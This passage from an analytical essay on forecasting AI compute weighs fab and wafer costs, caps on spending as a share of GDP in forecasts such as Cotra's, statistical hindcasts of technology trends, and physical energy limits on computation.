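The price buyers paid per transistor fell even less. Published estimates put TSMC's price for a finished wafer at about $3,000 for 28 nm and $17,000 for 5 nm. The 5 nm wafer costs 5.7 times as much and holds 7.6 times as many transistors, so the price per transistor fell by only about a quarter in ten years. Wafer prices can rise faster than capital costs because each wafer goes through more steps, processes cost more to develop, and a supplier with few competitors can charge more. The available figures don't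 separate these causes.

The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly measuring different things. Chip designers who buy wafers from TSMC have seen the price of a transistor stay nearly flat, while TSMC's capital cost per transistor has kept falling. Rhines (2019), in *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, found that revenue per transistor followed a predictable learning curve, but his curve covers the whole industry. Most transistors are in memory chips, so the industry average can keep falling even if processors get no cheaper per transistor.

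According to Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the cost per transistor was nearly flat for years and is now rising at N2 and A16, TSMC's two latest processes. TSMC says N2 is about 15% denser than the process before it, so transistors become more expensive if the price of a wafer rises by more than about 15%. When a new node doubled density, the wafer price could almost double without making transistors more expensive.

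Hutcheson's cost rule becomes much stricter for the same reason. Under the rule, wafer cost can rise 40% when density doubles, but only 5% when density rises by half, the average gain per node from 28 to 5 nm.

At a doubling time of 2.5 years, GPU FLOP per dollar rose about 16-fold in the decade when the price of a transistor on these processes fell by a quarter. Nearly all of the gain must have come from sources other than cheaper transistors, such as circuits designed for AI arithmetic and shorter number formats. A forecaster who extends that rate for decades is now mostly extrapolating improvements in design.

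Creative Strategies argues that AI companies will pay for more expensive transistors because the complete systems earn them so much. That is a reason to expect chipmakers to keep building advanced fabs, but computation won't necessarily get cheaper.

### Rupp and Selberherr's economic limit

*The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* (Rupp and Selberherr, 2010) predicted that economics would slow the growth of transistor counts before physics stopped it. Rupp and Selberherr thought unlimited economic growth might soon end, as Moore's "cleverness" had by 1975, and that slower growth in transistor counts would mean reaching the physical limit some years later. Moore had reached a similar view by 1995, when he told lithography engineers that progress would be "controlled from financial realities".

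Growth in transistor counts has slowed only modestly since then. In March 2010, when the article appeared, Nvidia released a processor with about 3 billion transistors. Its 2026 Rubin processor has 336 billion on two pieces of silicon. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, or every 2.8 years counting only one piece, compared with every two years under Moore's law.

The reason may be a limit on chip size rather than cost. A lithography machine can print only about 8.6 square centimetres in one exposure, and Nvidia's largest chips are now close to that size. The 2010 chip was a little over 5 square centimetres, so designers could still add transistors by making chips larger. Now they have to pack transistors more densely or join several pieces together. Rupp and Selberherr were right about the direction of the change, but we can't tell from the transistor counts whether they were right about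 the cause.

A more specific forecast from the same period failed. The market research firm iSuppli, quoted in Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009), put the usable limit at 20 to 18 nanometres, because tools would then be too expensive to pay for themselves in volume production. TSMC has since made 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm chips in volume. These names no longer match any dimension on the chip, which makes the forecast slightly harder to judge, but iSuppli's claim was about the cost of tools, and companies have kept buying them.

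iSuppli underestimated how much customers would pay and how many chips one plant could sell. Anyone who now names the last affordable node has to estimate the same two quantities, at a time when demand for AI chips is changing both.

### How the evidence compares with price-performance

Fab cost data cover a shorter period than price-performance data and have far fewer data points. Nordhaus's price-performance series goes back to hand calculation, and Epoch AI fitted its 2022 trend to 470 GPUs. The fab cost series here has usable figures for about half a dozen plants over 40 years, and the earliest figure comes from a book with no named author.

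The fab-cost trend is also far less precise than the trend in GPU price-performance. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of GPU price-performance was 2.24 to 2.72 years. Estimates of the doubling time for fab cost since 1995 run from about seven to 17 years, mostly because they use different definitions of a fab. Over 50 years, cost would grow about 140-fold at the fastest of these rates and about 8-fold at the slowest.

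Price-performance is also hard to define, but each GPU study specifies the number format it measured, and readers can recalculate the result. People who quote Rock's law disagree on what it covers and seldom mention capacity or inflation. In November 2025, Conversable Economist repeated the four-year doubling. At that rate, Moore's $2 billion would have grown to about $360 billion by then, far more than any fab costs.

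The evidence therefore doesn't support the chip-industry commenter's projection that fab cost will double every four years from 2020. It supports a weaker concern that is more relevant to FLOP per dollar. Fab cost per wafer of capacity was flat from about 1995 to 2010, then more than doubled in ten years, just as each new node began to add fewer transistors. A forecaster can test whether this continues by tracking each new plant's cost per wafer of capacity and the density of the chips it makes.

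## Why spending growth is capped and price-performance is not

Forecasters accept that some computing trends must end because nobody could pay for them to continue, but they apply this reasoning mostly to spending on AI training and seldom to price-performance. They let spending grow quickly for some years and then cap it at a share of GDP, while in many forecasts price-performance keeps rising for decades after spending has levelled off.

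Capping spending growth but not price-performance is reasonable, because spending, unlike FLOP per dollar, is part of the economy. But developing and making better chips costs money, so a forecaster also has to check how fast those costs need to grow.

### Cotra's spending path

Cotra's forecast assumes that the compute for the most expensive training run of 2025 will cost $1 billion. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, after which it grows with that economy at 3% a year. Hadshar quotes Cotra's reasons for each step in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

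Spending had to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. Cotra thought this matched the recent pace and that companies such as Google could afford it.

She based her 2040 estimate on the balance sheets of large technology companies. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and companies like these were worth about ten times their cash. She thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, to train a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost two to ten times as much as the final training run. She therefore estimated that a company would spend about $100 billion on the final run. A hundredfold rise in 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two years.

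Cotra based the spending ceiling on two American megaprojects. She put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that of the Apollo programme at 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. If the final training run costs 1% of GDP, the whole project would cost 2% to 10% by her own multiplier, so the ceiling is near the top of what these precedents support.

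Other forecasters have used the same figure. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Carey assumed in 2018 a limit of 1% of US GDP and expected spending growth to end within 3.5 to 10 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses Cotra's threshold and puts it at $233 billion in 2021.

The exact spending ceiling makes little difference to Cotra's forecast. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. Using that as the ceiling instead of 1% would delay later milestones by only about three years, because improvements in price-performance would soon make up for the lower spending.

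With Cotra's inputs, spending reaches its cap in about 2042, and price-performance reaches its own cap in about 2078. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes both as logistic curves, so growth in each slows gradually near the cap instead of stopping abruptly at these dates.

| Period | Doublings of compute from spending | Doublings from price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2042 | about 9 | about 7 |
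| 2042–2078 | about 1.5 | about 14 |

After 2042, price-performance provides about nine-tenths of the growth in affordable compute.

The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that spending doubles only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Hadshar found that this explained more of the gap between their results and Cotra's than any other input they had forecast. One team argued that if the earlier trend continued, spending would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of the largest companies. They were right that this couldn't happen, but their argument didn't show how far spending would rise before the trend ended. By 2023 the most expensive training run had already cost more than their median forecast for the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast of spending growth was better, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it "pretty close".

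### The same choice in other forecasts

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that growth in training compute would soon become unaffordable. They started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, and used Google's cloud prices to estimate what that trend would cost.

| What one training run would cost as much as | Date on the trend |
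|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion at today's GDP | October 2024 |
| US GDP | June 2026 |

Their Apollo figure is almost twice Epoch AI's, but training costs growing at this rate would cover the difference in a few months. Better chips would not delay the limit much either. If FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, training costs would pass US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. On the compute trend, compute doubles about 3.5 times a year, and even the faster improvement in price-performance offsets only half a doubling a year.

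Lohn and Musser concluded that OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. Epoch AI cites evidence that it was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Lohn and Musser also expected AI progress to rely less on scaling up compute, but training compute has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every 5.2 months. The 3.4-month trend couldn't continue because it led to an impossible endpoint, but that didn't rule out this slower growth.

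In a 2022 projection, Epoch AI let fast growth continue for longer and then return to an older rate. Training compute had been doubling every six months since about 2010, compared with about every 20 months before that, a rate Epoch AI associated with Moore's law. Three scenarios gave different lengths for the fast period:

| Scenario | Weight | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Fast growth continues for |
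|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 75% | 12 years | 8 years |
| Middle | 20% | 7 years | 12 years |
| Bullish | 5% | 4 years | 18 years |

Compute growth slows in all three because training budgets can't outgrow the economy by a wide margin for long. But the rate it slows to, a doubling every 20 months, doesn't fit the bearish scenario, which has the most weight. In that scenario, the cost of computation falls tenfold in 12 years, so it halves every 3.6 years. Once spending grows only 3% a year, compute would double every 3.1 years. A 20-month doubling would require price-performance to double every 1.8 years, twice as fast as in that scenario.

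The published median projection grows even faster, from 10^35.26 FLOP in 2050 to 10^43.32 in 2080, doubling about every 13 months. Epoch AI called these figures projections rather than predictions, and warned that growth could be much slower if Moore's law broke down. Still, the projection uses one rate of chip progress to calculate when fast growth must stop and a much faster rate for the decades afterwards.

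Several recent forecasts cover only a few years and don't use a share of GDP. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, examined bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses slower growth in compute at the leading AI company, and gives a significant chance of a slowdown soon because of limits on chip production, investment and energy.

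Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the group's forthcoming work, projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is the supply of EUV lithography machines, of which about 700 should exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to use 390 to 430 gigawatts of power. The report forecasts about 370 gigawatts in total, up from 30 at the start of 2026.

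A limit on machines is different from a limit on spending. If a gigawatt of data centre costs $40 billion to build, including chips (an illustrative figure), adding 340 gigawatts would cost almost $14 trillion. Spending 1% of US GDP for five years would pay for only about a ninth of that.

Epoch AI's recent forecasts extend more of the trends. *AI in 2030* assumes as its baseline that recent growth in investment, electrical power and other inputs will continue, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still expected this to hold through 2030. The earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that chip production could probably support a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by then.

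Training time is an exception. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so companies would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

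| Forecast | What slows, and when | What keeps growing | Reason for the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training spending, at 1% of GDP in about 2042 | FLOP per dollar, until about 2078 | Cost of past megaprojects |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Training compute, by about 2024 | FLOP per dollar, doubling every two to four years | Training would cost more than US GDP |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Training compute, 8 to 18 years after 2022 | Training compute, at a slower rate | Budgets can't keep outgrowing the economy |
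| AI 2027, 2025 | Nothing before December 2027 | World AI compute, 2.25-fold a year | – |
| Europe 2031 | World AI compute, to 1.25-fold a year by 2031 | Chip efficiency, which gigawatts don't measure | Supply of EUV machines |
| Epoch AI, 2025–2026 | Training time, at nine months in about 2027 | Spending, power and chip performance, through 2030 | Longer runs don't pay |

Forecasts that end by 2031 can use counts of lithography machines and planned data centres. Such counts aren't available for 2060, so long forecasts need a general rule about which trends can last.

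### Totals and ratios

The rule behind most of the long forecasts is that a total can't outgrow the economy forever, while a ratio can. AI spending is a share of what the economy produces. Suppose the share is s, the ceiling is c, spending grows at rate g and the economy at rate n, with both rates compounded continuously. Then:

years until the ceiling = ln(c ÷ s) ÷ (g − n)

This is finite whenever g is larger than n, so a total that grows faster than the economy must eventually slow down. FLOP per dollar isn't a share of anything, so it could rise a thousandfold while everyone's budget stayed the same, and only physical limits would stop it from rising further.

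At current growth rates, the formula gives very little time before spending reaches 1% of US GDP. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president has testified that the company plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure and about 0.16% of US GDP. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling every year, it would pass 1% in less than two years. Anthropic's compute spending is close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually, and at that rate it would pass 1% about as soon. Cotra's ceiling applies to a single training run, which uses only part of a company's compute, so a company's total compute spending could pass 1% before any one run did.

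Together, the two companies are spending at a rate of roughly $90 billion a year. Since the frontier labs use less than half of AI compute, total spending on it is probably at least twice that. Capital spending on AI is even larger, at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because data centre owners pay for buildings and chips years before customers have paid to use them.

Spending growth may slow before spending reaches any cap set as a share of GDP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger investments take longer. A company can rent $30 million of computing power almost at once. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $10 billion to $30 billion one with its own power plant takes two to three. If a company waited for each project to finish before starting one ten times larger, its spending could grow at most 3.2-fold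 a year with a two-year wait, or 2.2-fold with a three-year wait.

Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. But training costs are still rising 3.5-fold a year, much faster than Cotra projected. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost 1% of US GDP by about the end of 2029, more than a decade before she expected.

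If spending then stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. Epoch AI's current figures are about 0.6 doublings a year for price-performance and 2.3 for training compute, so growth would be about four times slower. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so six years' worth of scaling would take 20 to 25 years.

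AI could also raise the ceiling by making the economy grow faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives some weight to a projection in which the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion, keeps growing 4.1-fold a year until it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but argues that AI might differ because it could in principle do everything. Cotra's 3% growth rate leaves this possibility out. That is defensible because her forecast is about the years before anyone trains a transformative model, but it would be a poor assumption afterwards.

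### What a rising ratio costs

The rule is sound only if FLOP per dollar can keep rising without inputs that outgrow the economy. For most of the history of chips, the industry did outgrow it. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, gives the value added by American chip manufacturing as a share of US GDP:

| Year | Share of US GDP | Doubling time since the row above |
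|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.04% | – |
| 1965 | 0.09% | about 6 years |
| 1975 | 0.13% | about 19 years |
| 1985 | 0.26% | 10 years |
| 1995 | 0.70% | about 7 years |
| 2000 | almost 1% | about 10 years |

The share grew about tenfold between 1965 and 2000, doubling roughly every ten years. Over the same period, America went from making the vast majority of the world's chips to making about a third, so the worldwide industry must have grown even faster relative to the world economy. Much of the long price-performance record therefore comes from decades when chipmaking took a rising share of output, and a forecaster can't assume that the same improvement would have happened without that rise.

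That growth couldn't continue, because at the same pace the share would reach 100% around 2070. It would be between 5% and 6% today, but worldwide chip sales in 2026 are roughly $1 trillion, or about 1% of world output. That is about a tenth of what Moore's 1995 projection implied for 2025.

Between 2004 and 2014, the revenue of chip equipment makers barely grew, but GPU price-performance, measured in 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, doubled about every 2.5 years from 2006. This is the best historical evidence for treating price-performance differently from total spending. However, it covers only about a decade, and companies were increasing their research spending throughout.

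Flamm calculates that a new process node every three years cut the cost of a transistor by 21% a year when the cost of a square centimetre of silicon stayed level. In that calculation, only the cost of developing each node and building the fabs has to grow faster than the economy. But leading-edge wafer costs are no longer level.

Cotra expected much of the improvement to come from elsewhere. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her account of how price-performance could rise about 144-fold in roughly 20 years:

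more efficient transistors: 3-fold

chips designed for AI: 6-fold

research costs spread over a longer period: 2-fold

lower prices as chips improve more slowly: 2-fold

economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation: 2-fold

3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

That is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to her assumed rate. The two gains from slower improvement would need less research spending, so for the first 20 years her forecast is fairly consistent with a spending ceiling. But these gains are one-time and supply about seven of the 21 doublings she needs. For the rest she relied on unforeseen improvements and new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, without estimating their cost.

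The formula for spending also applies to the inputs to chip progress. The table shows how long each input could grow before reaching 1% of output, using two values for the return on research. Davidson's is about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending, and GATE's is 1.8.

| Input | Starting share | Required or assumed growth | Time until 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending | 0.16% of US GDP | 3-fold a year | Less than 2 years |
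| Chip research at Cotra's rate, with Davidson's return | 0.08% of world output | 5.7% a year | Almost a century |
| Chip research at Cotra's rate, with GATE's return | 0.08% of world output | 17% a year | About 20 years |
| One leading-edge fab, under Rock's law | 0.02% of world output | 19% a year | 27 years |

Chip research spending has to grow faster than the economy in both of its rows. With Davidson's return, it starts from a small enough share of the economy, and that share rises slowly enough, that a 50-year forecast never reaches the limit. With GATE's return, the forecaster has to cap research spending about as soon as Cotra caps training spending. So the fact that spending is a total and price-performance is a ratio doesn't by itself justify capping only spending. Forecasters have more reason to cap AI spending early because it is growing much faster than the inputs to chip progress.

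Most of these forecasts also ignore how the two trends affect each other. When spending grows faster than chip production, prices can rise. Lohn and Musser reported in 2022 that excess demand had pushed GPU prices to two or three times the retail price, and that Amazon's cloud prices for GPUs hadn't fallen since at least 2017. A cap on spending might therefore improve price-performance for a while by ending a shortage.

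Over a longer period, slower spending growth would probably slow price-performance growth too, because chipmakers fund research from sales. Suppose AI spending reaches Cotra's ceiling in 2042, chip sales then grow 3% a year, and chipmakers keep spending the same share of sales on research. With Davidson's figure for the return on research, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar would eventually lengthen from 2.5 years to about 4.6. If it lengthened immediately, price-performance would double about eight times between 2042 and 2078 instead of 14, and end up about 90 times lower than in Cotra's forecast. The real gap would be smaller, because research already under way would keep producing improvements and companies or governments could raise research budgets. But a forecaster who expects no slowdown at all after 2042 should explain who will pay for the extra research.

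## How far ahead an exponential can be projected

Even with full funding for research and fabs, price-performance may not keep improving at its past rate for 50 years. The rate could drift, as it has for other technologies, or chips could reach a physical limit. Economists and physicists have measured how quickly technology forecasts become inaccurate and have estimated several of the physical limits.

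### Hindcasts on many technologies

A hindcast uses the early part of a record to forecast the rest, then compares the forecast with the actual data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) runs hindcasts on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 years of yearly production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For each possible starting year of a forecast, the paper fits six rules to the data up to that point and extrapolates them.

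One rule was a time trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. A third made cost depend on annual production, to capture economies of scale. The others were variations or combinations of these.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the time trend did almost as well. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

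The two leading rules did equally well because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, which makes their forecasts nearly identical. A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. These tests support extending a cost trend while production keeps growing steadily, but they are little help in predicting price-performance once spending on chips slows down, as it does after 2042 in Cotra's forecast.

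### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a very similar set of data to work out how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than expected, the forecast for every later year is also 20% higher.

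A forecaster who has observed m yearly changes estimates the drift by averaging them, then extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error in log cost is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks between now and the forecast date, which add K² of variance each year. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift, which is estimated by averaging m yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. Over longer horizons, most of the uncertainty is about the drift.

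To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted pace, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because shocks persist and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a persistence parameter, θ, and a value of 0.63 for all technologies matched the errors well. With a long record, this makes the variance of the forecast errors about 1.9 times as large as in the simple formula.

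### What the formula gives for computing

One of their longest series is the price of a transistor. It has 38 yearly prices, so m is 37. The drift is −0.50 and K is 0.24. A drift of −0.50 means the price halved every 1.4 years. The table compares an extrapolation at that rate with ranges extending two standard deviations either side, which should contain the outcome about 95% of the time.

| Years ahead | Fall in price at a single rate | Range, simple formula | Range with persistent shocks |
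|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 27- to 820-fold | 15- to 1,500-fold |
| 30 | 3.3-million-fold | 95,000- to 110-million-fold | 26,000- to 410-million-fold |
| 50 | 72-billion-fold | 400-million- to 13-trillion-fold | 58-million- to 89-trillion-fold |

After 50 years, the top of the wider range is about 1.5 million times the bottom. The same range sounds fairly precise when it is given as an average halving time of 1.1 to 1.9 years over that period.

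Later prices allow a rough check of the formula. By Flamm's figures, the export price of Korean DRAM fell about 16-fold between 2005 and 2016. DRAM prices are more erratic than transistor prices (K is 0.38), and the formula gives a ten-year range from a 2.3-fold to a 3,500-fold fall. The outcome is well within that range, even though prices stopped falling in the last five years of the period. The formula does much worse for the transistors in leading processors. Its ten-year range for transistors starts at a 15-fold fall, but published estimates of TSMC's wafer prices imply that the price of these transistors fell by only about a quarter between 2012 and 2022. The comparison isn't exact, because most of the world's transistors are in memory chips and their average price may have kept falling. But anyone who had used the formula to forecast the price of processor transistors would have been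 far too confident.

The series don't include FLOP per dollar, but the method can give a rough range for it. Across the 53 technologies, faster improvement goes with larger shocks, and the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted implies a K of about 0.23 for something that doubles every 2.5 years. GPU price-performance has a record of about 19 years at that rate. With persistent shocks, the ranges are:

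| Years ahead | Gain in FLOP per dollar at a single rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16-fold | 1.4- to 180-fold |
| 30 | 4,100-fold | 17- to 1-million-fold |
| 50 | 1-million-fold | 230-fold to 4.8-billion-fold |

Barnett's 20,000-fold gain over 50 years and the superforecasters' 4,700-fold gain are both well inside the last range, so the past record doesn't rule out either gain, or Cotra's millionfold one. A doubling time of 20 years would give only a 6-fold gain, well below that range. Anyone who expects such a severe slowdown therefore needs a reason beyond ordinary variation, such as a limit on fab spending.

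If a forecaster trusts a 60-year record with the same average rate, the 50-year range narrows to between 2,500-fold and 440-million-fold, which is still far too wide to present as one number.

### Whether to weight the recent past

Cotra and Barnett disagreed about whether a slow decade should outweigh a longer and faster record. Farmer and Lafond studied a version of this question by varying how many years of data each forecast used. Forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16. They found much the same pattern up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had enough data for that.

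This favours Cotra's use of the longer record. In the random walk, a slow decade permanently lowers the level of price-performance, but the best forecast of future growth is still the average over the whole record. With K at 0.23, a 30-year forecast has more than twice the variance when the drift is estimated from 10 years of data instead of 40.

But the result is an average over many technologies, most of them chemicals, and it assumes that each has one underlying rate. Barnett's better argument was that chips lost a source of improvement when Dennard scaling ended. If that is right, the underlying rate was faster before the change than after it, and averaging the two periods gives a rate that is too fast. The hindcasts include technologies whose trends changed, so their errors account for some breaks of this kind, but they can't show whether this one is permanent.

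### Whether the rate was ever constant

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the assumption of a constant rate. They used six series, measuring performance and performance per dollar for each of storage, bandwidth and calculation speed. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, they rejected a constant exponential in favour of growth with a doubling time that shrank over the period.

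This is evidence against a constant rate, but in the opposite direction from Barnett's. It doesn't follow that growth will keep accelerating. Nagy and colleagues fitted three kinds of accelerating curve, and the data couldn't show which was right:

- A power function whose doubling time shrinks to zero at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so growth would have to leave the curve before then.
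- Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
- Two ordinary exponentials joined together, the later one steeper.

The joined exponentials scored best on five of the six series, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. This suggests that growth in computing sped up once and then held a steady rate, as Nordhaus concluded from his own data. If so, a forecaster could still extrapolate a constant rate from the later period. Kurzweil's curve had failed as a forecast by 2018.

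The data were also poorly suited to detecting a slowdown. They come from a collection published in 2006, before the slow decade that Cotra and Barnett argued about. Each series includes only record-setting machines, so a stall at the end would leave no new points rather than flatten the line. Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves might not predict future performance, and said the rising cost of fabs could end the trends before physical limits do.

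*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues the opposite, that technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term. It treats S-curves as descriptions of short stretches of a noisy exponential, and cites Farmer and Lafond among others. Farmer and Lafond's results support a stable average rate over one or two decades, but they are much weaker support for one over 50 years, because most of their data series are shorter than that.

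### The technologies missing from the tests

Hindcasts can also make trends look more dependable than they are, because failed technologies rarely leave long price records. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production. They argued that including many independent series would make any biases random. That argument works for measurement errors, but not if nearly every series exists because the product succeeded.

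Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They judged improvement over each technology's complete record, including the years they later used to score forecasts. The test could therefore exclude a technology that got cheaper for 15 years and then got more expensive. Computing has obviously improved so far, but a compute forecaster still wants to know about such reversals in other technologies.

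They did check whether the results depended on a few technologies, by repeatedly removing a random half of the sample. The errors grew in much the same way each time. But this check can't show how technologies missing from the original sample would have progressed. Even in this favourable sample, progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

### How little energy a calculation can use

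Physical limits could also end a trend that statistics would extend. The best known concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why resetting a bit produces heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. When a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, the difference between the two possible earlier states must therefore pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

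Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, around 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Conventional chips can't close most of that gap. They use CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much further it can go. They divided the energy into two parts:

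energy per FLOP = (transistor switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

Each switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to be reliable, and each 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, depending on how much circuitry the designer can remove. The wires are harder to improve because their capacitance per metre hardly changes as chips shrink. It stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Lower voltages would help a lot, but Ho and colleagues thought practical chips couldn't go below about 0.1 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today.

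They drew random values from the plausible range for each quantity and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, efficiency could improve about 200-fold. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true figure should have about a two-in-three chance of falling between 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

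GPU energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that rate continues from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2043 and the ends of the range in 2037 and 2049.

Earlier forecasts of an energy barrier give some reason to doubt Ho and colleagues' limit. In the early 2000s the chip industry's roadmap predicted that current leaking through idle transistors would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Engineers then adopted transistors of a new shape that leak far less, and a 2014 study put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy. But Ho and colleagues had already assumed that leakage would be negligible, so reducing it further wouldn't change their limit.

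### What the energy limit does to FLOP per dollar

Energy is a small part of the price of compute today. An H100 costs about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years takes only about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. As chips get cheaper, though, electricity sets a floor under the cost of a calculation. A dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules at that price, so at the central limit for 16-bit arithmetic

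2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10^7 joules per dollar ≈ 10^22 FLOP per dollar

Even if the chips were free, a dollar couldn't buy more than this. With 4-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^23. Both limits are below the 10^24 at which Cotra capped price-performance, so her forecast requires something better than CMOS, cheaper electricity, or both. Price-performance passes 10^22 in about 2062 on her original path and in about 2054 with her revised starting value.

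Cheaper electricity would raise the ceiling in proportion, so a tenfold fall in the price of electricity would allow about eight more years of growth at Cotra's rate. Farmer and Lafond found that the price of solar modules had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, but solar power also requires spending on installation, land and storage. The price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years.

Different hardware could remove the CMOS limit, and Ho and colleagues excluded optical, analog and several other kinds of chip from their estimate. But Landauer's limit applies to any computer that erases information. If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits and nothing else used energy, efficiency could improve about 500,000-fold from the H100. At the current pace, that improvement would take about 51 years, until 2073.

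Getting past that would require reversible computing, in which a machine never erases anything and recovers the energy it puts into each step. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can in principle be done this way, and Lloyd notes that engineers have built circuits based on this idea that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. Nobody has turned them into a competitive processor. Ho and colleagues think doing so would take a substantial redesign, because signals have to arrive with carefully matched delays.

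### Smaller transistors or more layers

Moore's law has a firmer limit if all the transistors stay in one layer. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 10,000 square nanometres per transistor. If density doubled every two years for 50 years, each transistor would have to fit into 0.0003 square nanometres, around a thousandth of the area of one face of a unit cell in silicon's crystal lattice.

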